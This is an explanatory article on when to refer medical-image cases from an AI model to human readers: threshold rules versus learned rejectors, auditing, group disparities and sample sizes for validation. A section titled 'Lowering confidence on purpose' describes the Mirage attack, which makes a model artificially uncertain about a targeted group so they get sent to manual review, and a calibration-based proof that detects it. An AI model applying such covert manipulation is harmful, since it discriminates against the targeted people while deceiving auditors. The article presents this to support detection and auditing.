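# Simple uncertainty thresholds or learned rejectors for referring cases from AI to humans

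## Threshold rules and learned rejectors

Hospitals and screening programmes use AI models to read medical images such as mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. In some systems, the model decides the cases it is likely to get right and refers the rest to a radiologist or an ophthalmologist, called the reader. Many papers call this referral "deferral". There are two kinds of rule for choosing which cases to refer. A threshold rule computes an uncertainty score for each image and refers every image whose score exceeds a fixed cut-off. A learned rejector is a trained function, which developers often fit to the past answers of the readers who will receive the cases. Advocates of threshold rules argue that they are easier to audit, validate and reset, and less prone to overfit to particular readers or hospitals, while advocates of learned rejectors argue that they can choose better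 cases to refer.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, shows how the pieces fit together. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, describe a system whose model returns two things for each photograph, a prediction of whether sight-threatening disease is present and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. If the estimate lies below a reference value, the system issues the diagnosis without further review. If it lies above, a medical expert looks at the photograph. ("Referral" also has a clinical sense here, since a patient with moderate or worse disease should see an ophthalmologist whoever reads the image. In what follows it means only that the model hands over the reading.)

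The share of photographs that go to the expert is the referral rate, and the remaining share is the coverage. Band and colleagues tested models across the whole range of referral rates, each time removing the most uncertain photographs and measuring performance on the rest. This is a fair test of an uncertainty score, but not of the whole system, because it does not measure how well the expert reads the removed photographs.

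### Where the uncertainty score comes from

An uncertainty score is a number computed from the model for each case, meant to be high when the model is likely to be wrong. The source that takes the least computation is the model's own output. A neural-network classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns raw outputs into one positive number for each possible answer, with the numbers summing to one. Softmax confidence is the largest of them, and the score is u(x) = 1 − max p, so a photograph with 0.80 on "disease" and 0.20 on "healthy" scores 0.20. Predictive entropy, −Σ p log p, uses all the numbers instead of only the largest. When there are only two possible answers, the two scores rank cases in the same order.

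Other scores need several predictions for the same image. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, and the spread of their answers is the score. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so each draw of the weights gives a separate prediction. That distribution is intractable to calculate exactly. A common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction, for instance 50 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time. Band and colleagues split the resulting uncertainty into two parts and use their sum for referral, because either part can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a noisy image, and equals the average entropy of the predictions from individual draws. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model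 and its training, and shows up as disagreement between draws.

More computation does not reliably produce a better uncertainty score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs, covering three diseases and three model configurations. In all nine combinations, ensemble spread separated right from wrong predictions less well than softmax confidence. For glaucoma with a general-purpose model, a system that tolerated 5% errors among the images it kept could keep 43.7% of all images using softmax confidence and 17.5% using ensemble spread. Averaging over 20 randomly altered copies of each image raised the figure to 60.8%, but did worse than softmax confidence on diabetic retinopathy. The ensemble members shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer, which probably limited how much they could disagree,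 so the result is weaker evidence about ensembles of separate networks.

Whatever the source of the score, the threshold rule is short:

refer case x if u(x) > t

The threshold t is a single number that sets the operating point, meaning the referral rate and the resulting error rates. The scores matter only for the order in which they rank the cases, so doubling both t and every score would send exactly the same images to the reader. When the model gives a single probability of disease, the rule amounts to two cut-offs. With t = 0.20, the system refers every photograph with a probability between 0.20 and 0.80, and calls those below healthy and those above diseased. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) treats the two cut-offs as separate choices, which lets a programme be stricter about one kind of error than the other.

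### How developers train a rejector

A learned rejector replaces the comparison between u(x) and t with a fitted function. Developers can fit it together with the diagnostic model or after that model is finished.

The joint method of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is still the starting point for Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. A classifier with K possible answers gets one more output, "refer", and its softmax layer now spreads probability over K + 1 options. Training uses triples of an image, the correct answer and the reader's answer. The loss for one image is

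−log p(correct answer) − [reader was right] × log p(refer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the reader was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second rewards probability on "refer" only for images that the reader got right. In use, the system refers an image when the "refer" output is at least as large as the largest of the others.

Joint training allows the classifier to specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone tries to serve both groups and is likely to separate the classes in neither, whereas a jointly trained one can fit the smaller group and refer the larger. However, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the method's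 estimate of the expert's chance of being right, calculated from the "refer" output, can exceed 1. In a simulation on small everyday photographs, this happened for 39.4% of the test images. Their alternative gives each answer and the "refer" option its own yes-or-no output, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

A post-hoc rejector leaves the finished diagnostic model unchanged. Its main appeal, according to Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, is that retraining a modern pretrained model can be too expensive. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, describe a simple recipe for cascades, in which a small model hands hard inputs to a larger one. The mathematics is the same when the second decider is a person. For each case in a held-out set, they compute a target of +1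 if only the second decider was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this target from the first model's output probabilities, and the system refers a case when the prediction exceeds a cost c. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) simplifies the problem further when there is one expert and answers are either right or wrong. It trains a yes-or-no classifier only on cases where exactly one of the model and the expert was right, since the choice doesn't affect the number of errors in the other cases.

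A learned rejector is reader-aware if it is trained on records of readers' answers, but a developer can also train one without them, to recognise the model's likely errors, with a fixed penalty for each referral. A learned rejector can also be a threshold rule. In *Predict Responsibly*, for example, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained two cut-offs on top of a finished model. In a yes-or-no task, any rejector that receives only the model's probability can only choose which ranges of that probability to refer. To treat two photographs with the same probability differently, it needs the image or other information about the case.

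### The best possible rule

Write m(x) for the chance that the model is right on case x, and h(x) for the chance that the reader is. Their difference, h(x) − m(x), is the reader advantage. Let each referral cost c, measured in errors: c = 0.05 means that the programme will accept up to twenty referrals to avoid one error. If the model keeps the case, the expected cost is its chance of error, 1 − m(x). If the reader takes it, the expected cost is 1 − h(x) + c. The second is smaller exactly when

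h(x) − m(x) > c

so the best possible rule refers a case when the reader advantage exceeds the cost of a referral. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved this for a general c, and Mozannar and Sontag had proved it for referrals that cost nothing. Soen and colleagues state the rule for any measure of loss, which lets a missed disease weigh more than a false alarm. The same rule covers a clinic with a fixed number of reading slots. Each referral rate corresponds to some value of c, and the slots go to the cases with the largest reader advantage.

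Nobody can apply this rule directly, because m(x) and h(x) can't be observed for any single case, but it is a benchmark for the rules people can build. Compared with this benchmark, a threshold rule leaves out h(x), and its score u(x) is at best a proxy for 1 − m(x).

Two cases are enough to show what the gap can cost. Suppose that the clinic can refer only one of them.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
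| Model's chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| First reader's chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| First reader's advantage | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Second reader's chance of being right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second reader's advantage | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the first reader on duty, a threshold refers B, since the model's confidence is lower on it. Case B might be a blurred photograph that the model reads badly and the reader slightly worse. Under this rule the model answers A and the reader answers B, so if the two types are equally common, the average accuracy is (0.80 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.725. Referring nothing gives 0.75, so the threshold uses the reader's time and lowers accuracy. The best rule refers A and leaves B with the model, for (0.95 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.825.

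With the second reader, the reader advantage is larger for B, so both rules now refer B and reach (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, against 0.80 for referring A. Only the reader differs between the two situations, since the model and its uncertainty scores are the same.

### When a threshold loses nothing

Jitkrittum and colleagues generalize this observation into a condition. If ranking cases by m(x), from lowest to highest, gives the same order as ranking them by reader advantage, from largest to smallest, then a threshold on m(x) matches the best possible rule at every referral rate. A reader who is equally accurate on all cases, like the second reader, satisfies this condition because h(x) is constant, so the case with the lowest m(x) always has the largest advantage. Experiments in which the condition fails, such as those with a second decider who is good at only some kinds of case, belong to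 the question of when added complexity helps.

Equal accuracy is sufficient but not necessary. The reader may find the same cases hard as the model does, as long as the reader's accuracy falls by less than the model's from the easier case to the harder one. Between A and B, the model's chance of being correct drops by 0.10. A reader whose chance drops by 0.05 would still have the larger advantage on B, and a threshold would still choose correctly. The first reader's chance drops by 0.30, which reverses the order. Whether a threshold chooses correctly therefore depends on how steeply the reader's accuracy falls as cases get harder for the model, which overall accuracy does not measure.

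Madras and colleagues had reached a matching result for training objectives in 2017. They compared rejection learning, in which the system incurs a fixed penalty whenever it declines to answer, with learning to defer, in which it is penalised for the mistakes of whoever answers next. They proved that the two objectives are equivalent when the next decision-maker has the same loss on every case, because the penalty can include that constant. They argue that real decision-makers seldom have a constant loss, and give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

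Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer and a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Reviewing a case to which the model assigns probability p then removes an expected error of min(p, 1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. When the aim is overall accuracy, a limited review budget should therefore go to the cases nearest 0.5. This conclusion depends on the reviewer being perfect, so a real screening programme would have to check that assumption against its own readers.

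A reader's accuracy can be the same for all cases and still change over time. For such a reader, with accuracy h, the best cut-off on the model's chance of error is t = 1 − h + c, where c is the referral cost. With c = 0.05, t is 0.15 when the reader is right 90% of the time and rises to 0.25 if fatigue lowers that to 80%. The order in which cases should be referred stays the same. When fatigue affects some kinds of case more than others, the order can change as well. Mou and colleagues write the best rule with a reader accuracy that depends on both the case and the time.

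These guarantees concern the model's true chance of being right, but in practice a threshold uses a score that only approximates it. If the score ranks the model's errors badly, the threshold will refer the wrong cases even when the reader is equally accurate on every case. A reader-aware rejector must also estimate the reader's accuracy, which helps only if the reader's mistakes are predictable from the information the rejector receives. Otherwise, as Jitkrittum and colleagues point out, its best estimate for every case is the reader's average accuracy, and the learned rule reduces to a threshold on the model's confidence.

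## What an auditor can check in each kind of rule

A threshold rule ignores what the human reader is good at, but its advocates argue that an outsider can check it. Each referral depends on a single comparison between a score and a threshold, so anyone with a log of the score, the threshold and the date can repeat a past decision. To change its policy, the hospital changes one number, and it can record who changed it and when.

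| Case | Date | Score | Threshold | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 February | 0.22 | 0.20 | Reader |
| 2 | 27 February | 0.17 | 0.20 | Model |
| 3 | 3 March | 0.22 | 0.25 | Model |
| 4 | 4 March | 0.31 | 0.25 | Reader |

In this invented log, cases 1 and 3 have the same score but different outcomes because the hospital raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 between them. An auditor can also work out what would have happened at another threshold. At 0.15, for example, all four cases would have gone to a reader.

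Banks already keep records like this for the software that flags suspicious payments. Under *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), a bank should document its threshold values and the assumptions behind them, review the programme at least once a year, and require a compliance officer or senior management to approve changes.

Repeating the comparison is easier than recomputing the score. To verify the logged score, an auditor also needs the stored image and the exact version of the model. With Monte Carlo dropout, scores vary slightly from run to run. Unless the hospital also stores the random seed, which determines which parts of the network the program switches off, the system may refer a borderline case on one run and keep it on the next.

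### Auditing a threshold step by step

An auditor can start with records of which model version ran at which threshold between which dates, who chose the threshold, and on what evidence. The evidence matters in banking, where regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let the number of available staff drive their test results, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), a trade-press answer about money-laundering checks. A hospital with a fixed number of reading slots can legitimately set its threshold by capacity, but the auditor should still see the resulting error rate.

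Next, the auditor compares every logged score with the threshold again. If a case scored above the threshold and no reader saw it, either the software failed or somebody overrode it without recording that. The auditor also runs the archived model on the stored images from a random sample of cases, to confirm that it produced the logged scores.

These checks show that the system followed its rule, but not that the threshold is in the right place. To check the threshold, the auditor has to re-examine cases that the model decided alone. Those just below the threshold are the most informative, because a slightly stricter rule would have sent them to a reader. Bank examiners likewise test transactions on both sides of the alert threshold to verify that it is adequate.

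Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the auditor draws 200 cases with scores between 0.18 and 0.20. A panel of specialists establishes the correct answers, and one of the regular readers reads the same images without seeing the model's answers. If the model was wrong on 24 cases (12%) and the reader on 10 (5%), the reader advantage at the threshold is 0.07. A programme that considers a referral worthwhile if it prevents at least 0.05 errors on average should then lower the threshold to refer more cases. If the reader had been wrong on 20 cases, the advantage would be only 0.02, and the programme would probably be referring too many cases already. Percentages from 200 cases are rough, and the sample size needed depends on how rare the errors are.

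The auditor also needs some cases from far below the threshold, since a model can be confidently wrong. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a procedure for US bank examiners, is a useful example of how to draw such samples. Examiners document the factors they used to select accounts, keep a list of the accounts they sampled, and set the sample size according to known weaknesses and earlier findings.

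If later tests have established the correct diagnoses, the auditor can compare the two sides of the threshold without any re-reading. Patients with scores of 0.199 and 0.201 should be nearly alike, but the model decided the first case and a reader the second, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures how much more accurate readers are than the model there. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) applied it to referral. It works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. The main check, according to *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025), is whether important baseline characteristics, such as age, also jump there. They might if, for example, staff retake photographs that score slightly too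 high.

The method needs a lot of data near the cut-off. On four real datasets, Palomba and colleagues couldn't distinguish many effects from zero, which they attribute partly to small test sets. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by storing the model's answer even when a reader decides the case, so that the auditor can compare the two answers on every referred case. This comparison also measures what the readers contributed, which the commonly reported gain in overall accuracy understates. If a system refers 10% of cases and is 2 points more accurate overall than the model alone, the gain on the referred cases is 20 points.

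### What a learned rejector adds to the audit

Most learned rejectors also produce a score and apply a cut-off, as Palomba and colleagues point out. Much of the audit is therefore the same, including the log, the repeated comparison and the sample from just below the cut-off. But a reader-aware rejector bases its score on the past performance of particular people, so the auditor has to examine their records too.

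To recompute a rejector's past scores, an auditor needs an archived copy of its weights. The auditor also needs the training data, because nobody can read a rule off the weights of a large network. Small faults in these data can have large effects. In the method of Jitkrittum and colleagues, a wrong reference diagnosis in a yes-or-no task changes a target from +1 to −1, which trains the rejector to keep similar images when it should refer them.

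An auditor would also want to know who read each image in the reader records, whether they had already seen the model's answer, and whether they worked under the same time pressure as in the clinic. Records from an unhurried research study may overstate how well the same radiologist reads at the end of a shift.

An auditor can check a threshold by reading the rule, but has to test how a learned rejector behaves. The auditor runs the rejector on cases outside its training data and measures referral rates and errors for each kind of patient. If the rejector estimates the reader's accuracy, the auditor can also check that the reader is right about 90% of the time on cases with an estimate of 90%. Verma and Nalisnick's method allows this check for every case, unlike the older joint method.

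A change to a threshold is also easier to audit than a change to a learned rejector. Raising an uncertainty threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 only removes cases from human review, so the auditor knows exactly which cases to check. Retraining a rejector can move cases in both directions even if the referral rate stays the same, so results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. The threshold has this advantage only while the diagnostic model stays fixed, because updating that model changes every score.

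| Audit task | Threshold on the model's confidence | Reader-aware rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a past comparison | Score, threshold and date | Score, cut-off and date |
| Recompute the score | Image and model version | Image, model version and rejector version |
| Test the position of the cut-off | Correct answers and fresh readings for cases near it | The same |
| Find the source of a bad score | The model's training data | The model's training data, the rejector's training data and the reader records |
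| Change the referral rate | Change one number | Change one number |

### A simple rule on an opaque score

With a threshold, an auditor can check that a case was referred because of its uncertainty score, but not why the score was high. If a photograph scores 0.31 against a cut-off of 0.25, the log shows that the system referred it because of its score. The log does not show whether the photograph was blurred, the patient had an unusual eye, or the training data included few similar patients. Splitting the score into aleatoric and epistemic parts narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the cause in an individual case.

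Like a threshold rule, a learned rejector usually doesn't show what led to its score. According to *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study of systems that decline to answer when they can't give a good explanation, no earlier referral strategy of either kind considers the role of explanations. The threshold rule's advantage is therefore limited to showing how a score led to a decision.

### One threshold and unequal groups

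Even with a single cut-off for everyone, the score may work better for some patients than for others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a single confidence threshold on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, and measured each group's accuracy on the cases that the model kept. Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the threshold became stricter, but the group with the lowest accuracy often improved less than the others and sometimes became less accurate.

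In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of cases on which it was most confident. Accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two widened from 12 points to 20. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which the model predicts hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model declined more cases. Replacing softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results.

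The X-ray collection shows how this can happen in medicine. The task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently label a patient as healthy who has fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet. Because the uncertainty score is low, no reader sees the image, so referral doesn't catch this error even though it removes many errors in other groups.

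Jones and colleagues also proved that a stricter threshold lowers accuracy on a group's kept cases if the model was right on less than half of the group to begin with. The proof assumes that the group's confidence scores, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, have a symmetric distribution of a common type that includes the bell curve. They also compared each system with a reference that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The real thresholds did substantially worse than the reference for the worst group.

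The study used datasets in which earlier researchers had already found misleading shortcuts of this kind, so its results show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is. It also did not measure the readers' answers on the cases that the model declined. Training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it served worst partly remedied the problem. The worst groups then improved consistently as the threshold became stricter, but this training needs a group label for every case.

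An auditor can't detect a disparity between groups from a log of only the score, threshold and date. The hospital also has to record the characteristics that define the groups, and the auditor has to measure referral rates and errors for each group. The same applies to learned rejectors. Palomba and colleagues tested seven referral methods on a chest X-ray dataset and, for the most accurate one, estimated how much the readers improved on the model for the referred images. When the system referred 20% of cases, the gain for male patients was about 26 points. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that referral helped men but not women, though a test with few female patients could miss a real gain.

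### Lowering confidence on purpose

An operator can also corrupt the score deliberately. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants, but fears regulators might notice if it rejects them, could make its model artificially uncertain about them and so send them to a slow manual review that many will abandon. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is practical, using an attack called Mirage.

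Mirage trains the model normally on everyone outside the target group. Inside the group, it pulls the model's output towards a distribution in which the correct answer has probability

ε + (1 − ε) / C

where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number that the operator chooses. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the correct answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.60. The model still picks the right answer, but with 60% confidence, and a rule that refers everything below 80% will refer the whole group.

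In one test, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.61% before the attack and 93.73% after it. An auditor who checked accuracy would find nothing wrong, and every score in the referral log would be on the correct side of the threshold.

The attack leaves a trace in the model's calibration. Predictions made with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time, but the model was right on about 94% of this group. Rabanser and colleagues therefore sort the predictions on a reference set into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. The average gap over all bins, known as the expected calibration error, rose from 0.0094 to 0.0292 in the loan test. It stayed small because the target group made up only about 2% of the data. The gap in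 the bin the attack targeted was 0.1135, so an auditor should look at each bin separately.

A dishonest lender might give the auditor false scores, and an honest one might refuse to reveal a valuable model. The proposed check addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to its model so that it cannot swap in another later. It then proves that each score on the reference set came from that model, that each prediction went into the correct bin, and that the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough without the calibration test, because a model altered by Mirage really does produce the low scores.

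The check misses the attack if the reference set contains too few people from the target group. Calibration can also be poor for innocent reasons, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. A higher ε makes the attack weaker but harder to detect. The check is also slow for images. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, compared with an estimated 333 seconds for a network that judged age from photographs of faces. At that rate, a reference set of 1,000 images would take almost four days.

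None of this favours learned rejectors. An operator could train a rejector to refer the same applicants directly, and the calibration check would not work unless the rejector's output estimated something observable, such as the reader's accuracy. With a confidence score, an auditor can at least compare the score with the observed frequency it is supposed to match.

### Whether learned abstention can be auditable

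By contrast, Chandrasekaran (2026) argues in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* that a developer can build a learned rule to meet the same standard. The paper supports this with a text model that answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD sends the case for review. The model learns TBD from examples, mainly pairs of sentences in which the first neither supports nor contradicts the second. For instance, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" doesn't establish that the manager approved all the new projects.

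The thresholds are stored outside the model's weights, and the system falls back to TBD if no answer reaches its threshold. An operator can therefore make the system more cautious by raising them, without retraining the model. Each log entry holds the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final answer. Chandrasekaran asks that a reviewer be able to identify the model and data behind a result, rerun the evaluation, reconstruct the routing rule, inspect the calibration, and read the threshold policy separately from the model. A learned rule can meet all five conditions, which weakens the claim that only a threshold rule can be audited.

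The experiments are less persuasive. The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. Of the 14,064 cases that belonged in review, it answered YES or NO to 2,872, about one in five, and its average confidence in the wrong YES answers was 74%. Chandrasekaran reports a macro F1 of 0.825, against 0.495 for the same model forced to choose between YES and NO. Macro F1 averages performance over the three answers (YES, NO and TBD), so a system that can never answer TBD scores zero on one of the three. A comparison with a separately trained yes-or-no model and a threshold would be more informative, but Chandrasekaran leaves it to future work. The experiments also don't test the emotion and value signals described as "steering" in the title, because the emotion component was switched off.

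The model's last round of training used only 323 hard examples. It left the macro F1 score almost unchanged but cut the error rate among answers with at least 85% confidence from 5.58% to 4.85%. An auditor would have trouble tracing those examples, because the files no longer record which source each one came from and the release does not include the raw training data. The calibration error on the validation cases is 0.0338 in one report and 0.0413 in another because the two used different binning procedures, so an auditor would need to know the procedure as well as the number. The model learned from labels for insufficient evidence, not from readers' answers, so the study doesn't test the hardest part of auditing a reader-aware rejector.

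A more ambitious approach is to make the learned rule itself readable. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does this for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30% of which are never transplanted. The paper's system recommends whether to offer a kidney down the waiting list in the normal order or bypass that order because the kidney is likely to go to waste. It uses two models made of explicit rules, such as a range for the donor's age combined with a range for a blood test. For each rule, it calculates a 99% confidence interval for the chance that a patient accepts such a kidney within the first 100 offers. If the whole interval lies on one side of a two-thirds cut-off, the rule supports a decision. If neither model supports a decision, or the two conflict, the system refers the case to a human.

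Here the reason for a referral is more than a number. For one type of kidney with signs of scarring, the interval ran from 0.486 to 0.710, and the second model had no rule that applied. Past data were not enough to tell which side of the cut-off that type belonged on. A surgeon can read the list of characteristics that define the type.

The system settled 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys in this way, and an auditor could examine the 113 rules behind those decisions instead of each kidney. As a proof of concept, a language model compared each rule with the medical literature. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending the kidneys under 43 others to physicians, and considering the opposite decision for the remaining eight. Six of those eight concerned acute kidney injury, where recent studies suggest that past reluctance to accept the organs may have been unjustified. An auditor could not have found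 that reluctance by reading a threshold on an opaque score. However, the language model chose most of the literature and devised the criteria itself, and Pollack and colleagues say the audit still needs a more extensive clinical review.

The readable system performed modestly worse than a more complex model whose reasoning nobody can read. The average penalty for its decisions, which counts wasted kidneys and unfair bypasses, was 9.1% higher. About two-thirds of the difference came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one of the two models supported a decision. The approach also depends on data with named columns, such as age and blood results. A retinal photograph consists of millions of pixels, which a developer would first have to turn into characteristics that a reader recognises before anyone could write such rules.

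## How much data it takes to validate each rule

Even a hospital that can audit every referral needs cases with known correct answers to measure how often its system makes mistakes. Testing a finished rule takes the same number of cases whether the rule is a threshold or a large learned rejector. Choosing a rule takes more, and the extra number grows with the number of rules the hospital chooses from. A threshold therefore takes fewer cases to choose than a learned rejector, because there are fewer candidates.

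### Testing a finished rule

Suppose a hospital freezes its system, so that nobody changes the model, the referral rule or the cut-off, and then collects new cases. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most 1% of the cases it decides alone. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n unreferred cases would be 0.99^n. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 299:

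0.99^298 = 0.05004

0.99^299 = 0.04954

So 299 unreferred cases without an error are enough. If the rule refers 20% of cases, the hospital has to collect about 374 cases in total to get them.

The amount of data needed to validate a rule does not depend on the rule's form. Both a threshold and a learned rejector sort new cases into two groups, and the hospital counts the errors in one of them. This is true even though a learned rejector can have many more parameters than a threshold, which is a single number. The post-hoc rejector that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and it has about 65,000 weights if the first model has 1,000 possible answers.

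*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on systems that decline to answer scientific questions, proves that for a fixed threshold, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Here n is the number of cases the system answered rather than referred. By this bound, a hospital needs 738 answered cases to measure the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A system that refers nearly every case answers few, so its measured error rate is unreliable.

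Each error found raises the number of cases needed. For the same 1% limit, the hospital needs 473 unreferred cases if it finds one error, 628 if it finds two and 1,049 if it finds five. It should plan to find some errors, because even a rule with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making none in 299 cases.

### Choosing among many rules

Now suppose the hospital tries 20 thresholds on the same cases and, among those that pass, keeps the one with the lowest referral rate. Each threshold that is too lax has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 such thresholds were tested independently, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real chance is lower because the tests overlap. Every case left to the model under a strict threshold is also left to it under a laxer one.

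The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that works however much the tests overlap. It divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each of 20 thresholds may pass by luck only 0.25% of the time. The hospital then needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.0025, which gives n = 597. The general formula for k candidates is

n ≥ ln(0.05 / k) / ln(0.99)

| How the hospital arrived at the rule | Chance of passing by luck allowed for each candidate | Error-free unreferred cases needed |
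|---|---|---|
| One frozen rule | 5% | 299 |
| Chosen from 20 thresholds | 0.25% | 597 |
| Chosen from 400 pairs of cut-offs | 0.0125% | 895 |
| Chosen from 1 million rejectors | 0.000005% | 1,673 |

The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so 50,000 times as many candidates require less than three times as many cases. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) includes a theorem with the same logarithmic growth. It requires at least 3 log(|G|/δ)/ε examples to learn which cases to decline, where |G| is the number of candidate rules, δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is the accepted error.

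A neural network has far more than a million candidates. If each of its 65,000 weights is a 32-bit number, the same formula requires about 144 million error-free cases. This is a worst case, and networks often work on new data after far less training, but it is why nobody should certify a learned rejector on the cases that trained it. The practical solution is to train the rejector on one set of cases, freeze it and test it on a different set. The test set then needs to be no larger than for a threshold, but the hospital also has to supply the training set.

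### Thresholds in a preset order

Thresholds have a natural order, so a hospital can avoid the multiple-testing correction by testing them from the strictest, which refers the most cases, to the laxest. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented example with 2,000 test cases and a limit of 1% on the error rate among unreferred cases. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were 1%.

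| Threshold | Unreferred cases | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.10 | 900 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 0.15 | 1,200 | 6 | 4.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 9 | 10.8% |
| 0.25 | Not tested | | |

The first three thresholds pass at 5%, the fourth fails, and the hospital uses 0.15. With the Bonferroni correction for five thresholds, each chance would have to be at most 1%, so none of the four the hospital tested would have passed.

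The preset order works because the hospital can approve a threshold whose true error rate is above 1% only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come after it. This method is called fixed sequence testing. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses it to decide how many items to recommend and cites a 2003 article by Wiens for it.

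The hospital has to fix the order in which it tests the thresholds before it looks at the results, and it has to stop at the first failure. It also has to start with a threshold that leaves the model enough cases. With only 200 unreferred cases, the first test fails even if the model makes no errors, because a model with a 1% error rate would have a 13% chance (0.99^200) of making none.

Learned rejectors offer this saving too. Once a developer has trained a rejector on other cases and frozen it, its possible cut-offs also have a natural order, so the hospital can set the cut-off in the same way, and the rejector is at a disadvantage only in its training.

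### Guarantees for a threshold chosen on the data

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) automates this kind of test. The user sets a limit on the error rate among unreferred cases and an accepted chance, δ, of exceeding it. The method sorts the calibration cases (cases with known answers, set aside for choosing the threshold) by confidence and starts in the middle. If the threshold there passes, it tries a laxer one, and if not, a stricter one, halving the range each time. With 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, so each step gets one thirteenth of δ. If δ is 5%, a threshold with no errors among its unreferred cases would need at least 554 of them to pass, fewer than when testing 20 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction.

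They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of the images. With a 1% limit on the error rate and δ = 0.1%, the system kept 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it kept. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra.

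The guarantee on the error rate holds regardless of how good the uncertainty score is. A bad score lowers coverage, because the method has to refer many more cases to stay under the limit.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalized the approach. The method tests the hypothesis that a candidate setting's error rate exceeds the limit, and approves the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. A correction for testing many settings keeps the chance of approving even one bad setting below δ. The hospital can then choose any approved setting, such as the one with the lowest referral rate, without a further correction for reusing the data. In the paper's experiments, fixed sequence testing approved considerably more settings than the Bonferroni correction.

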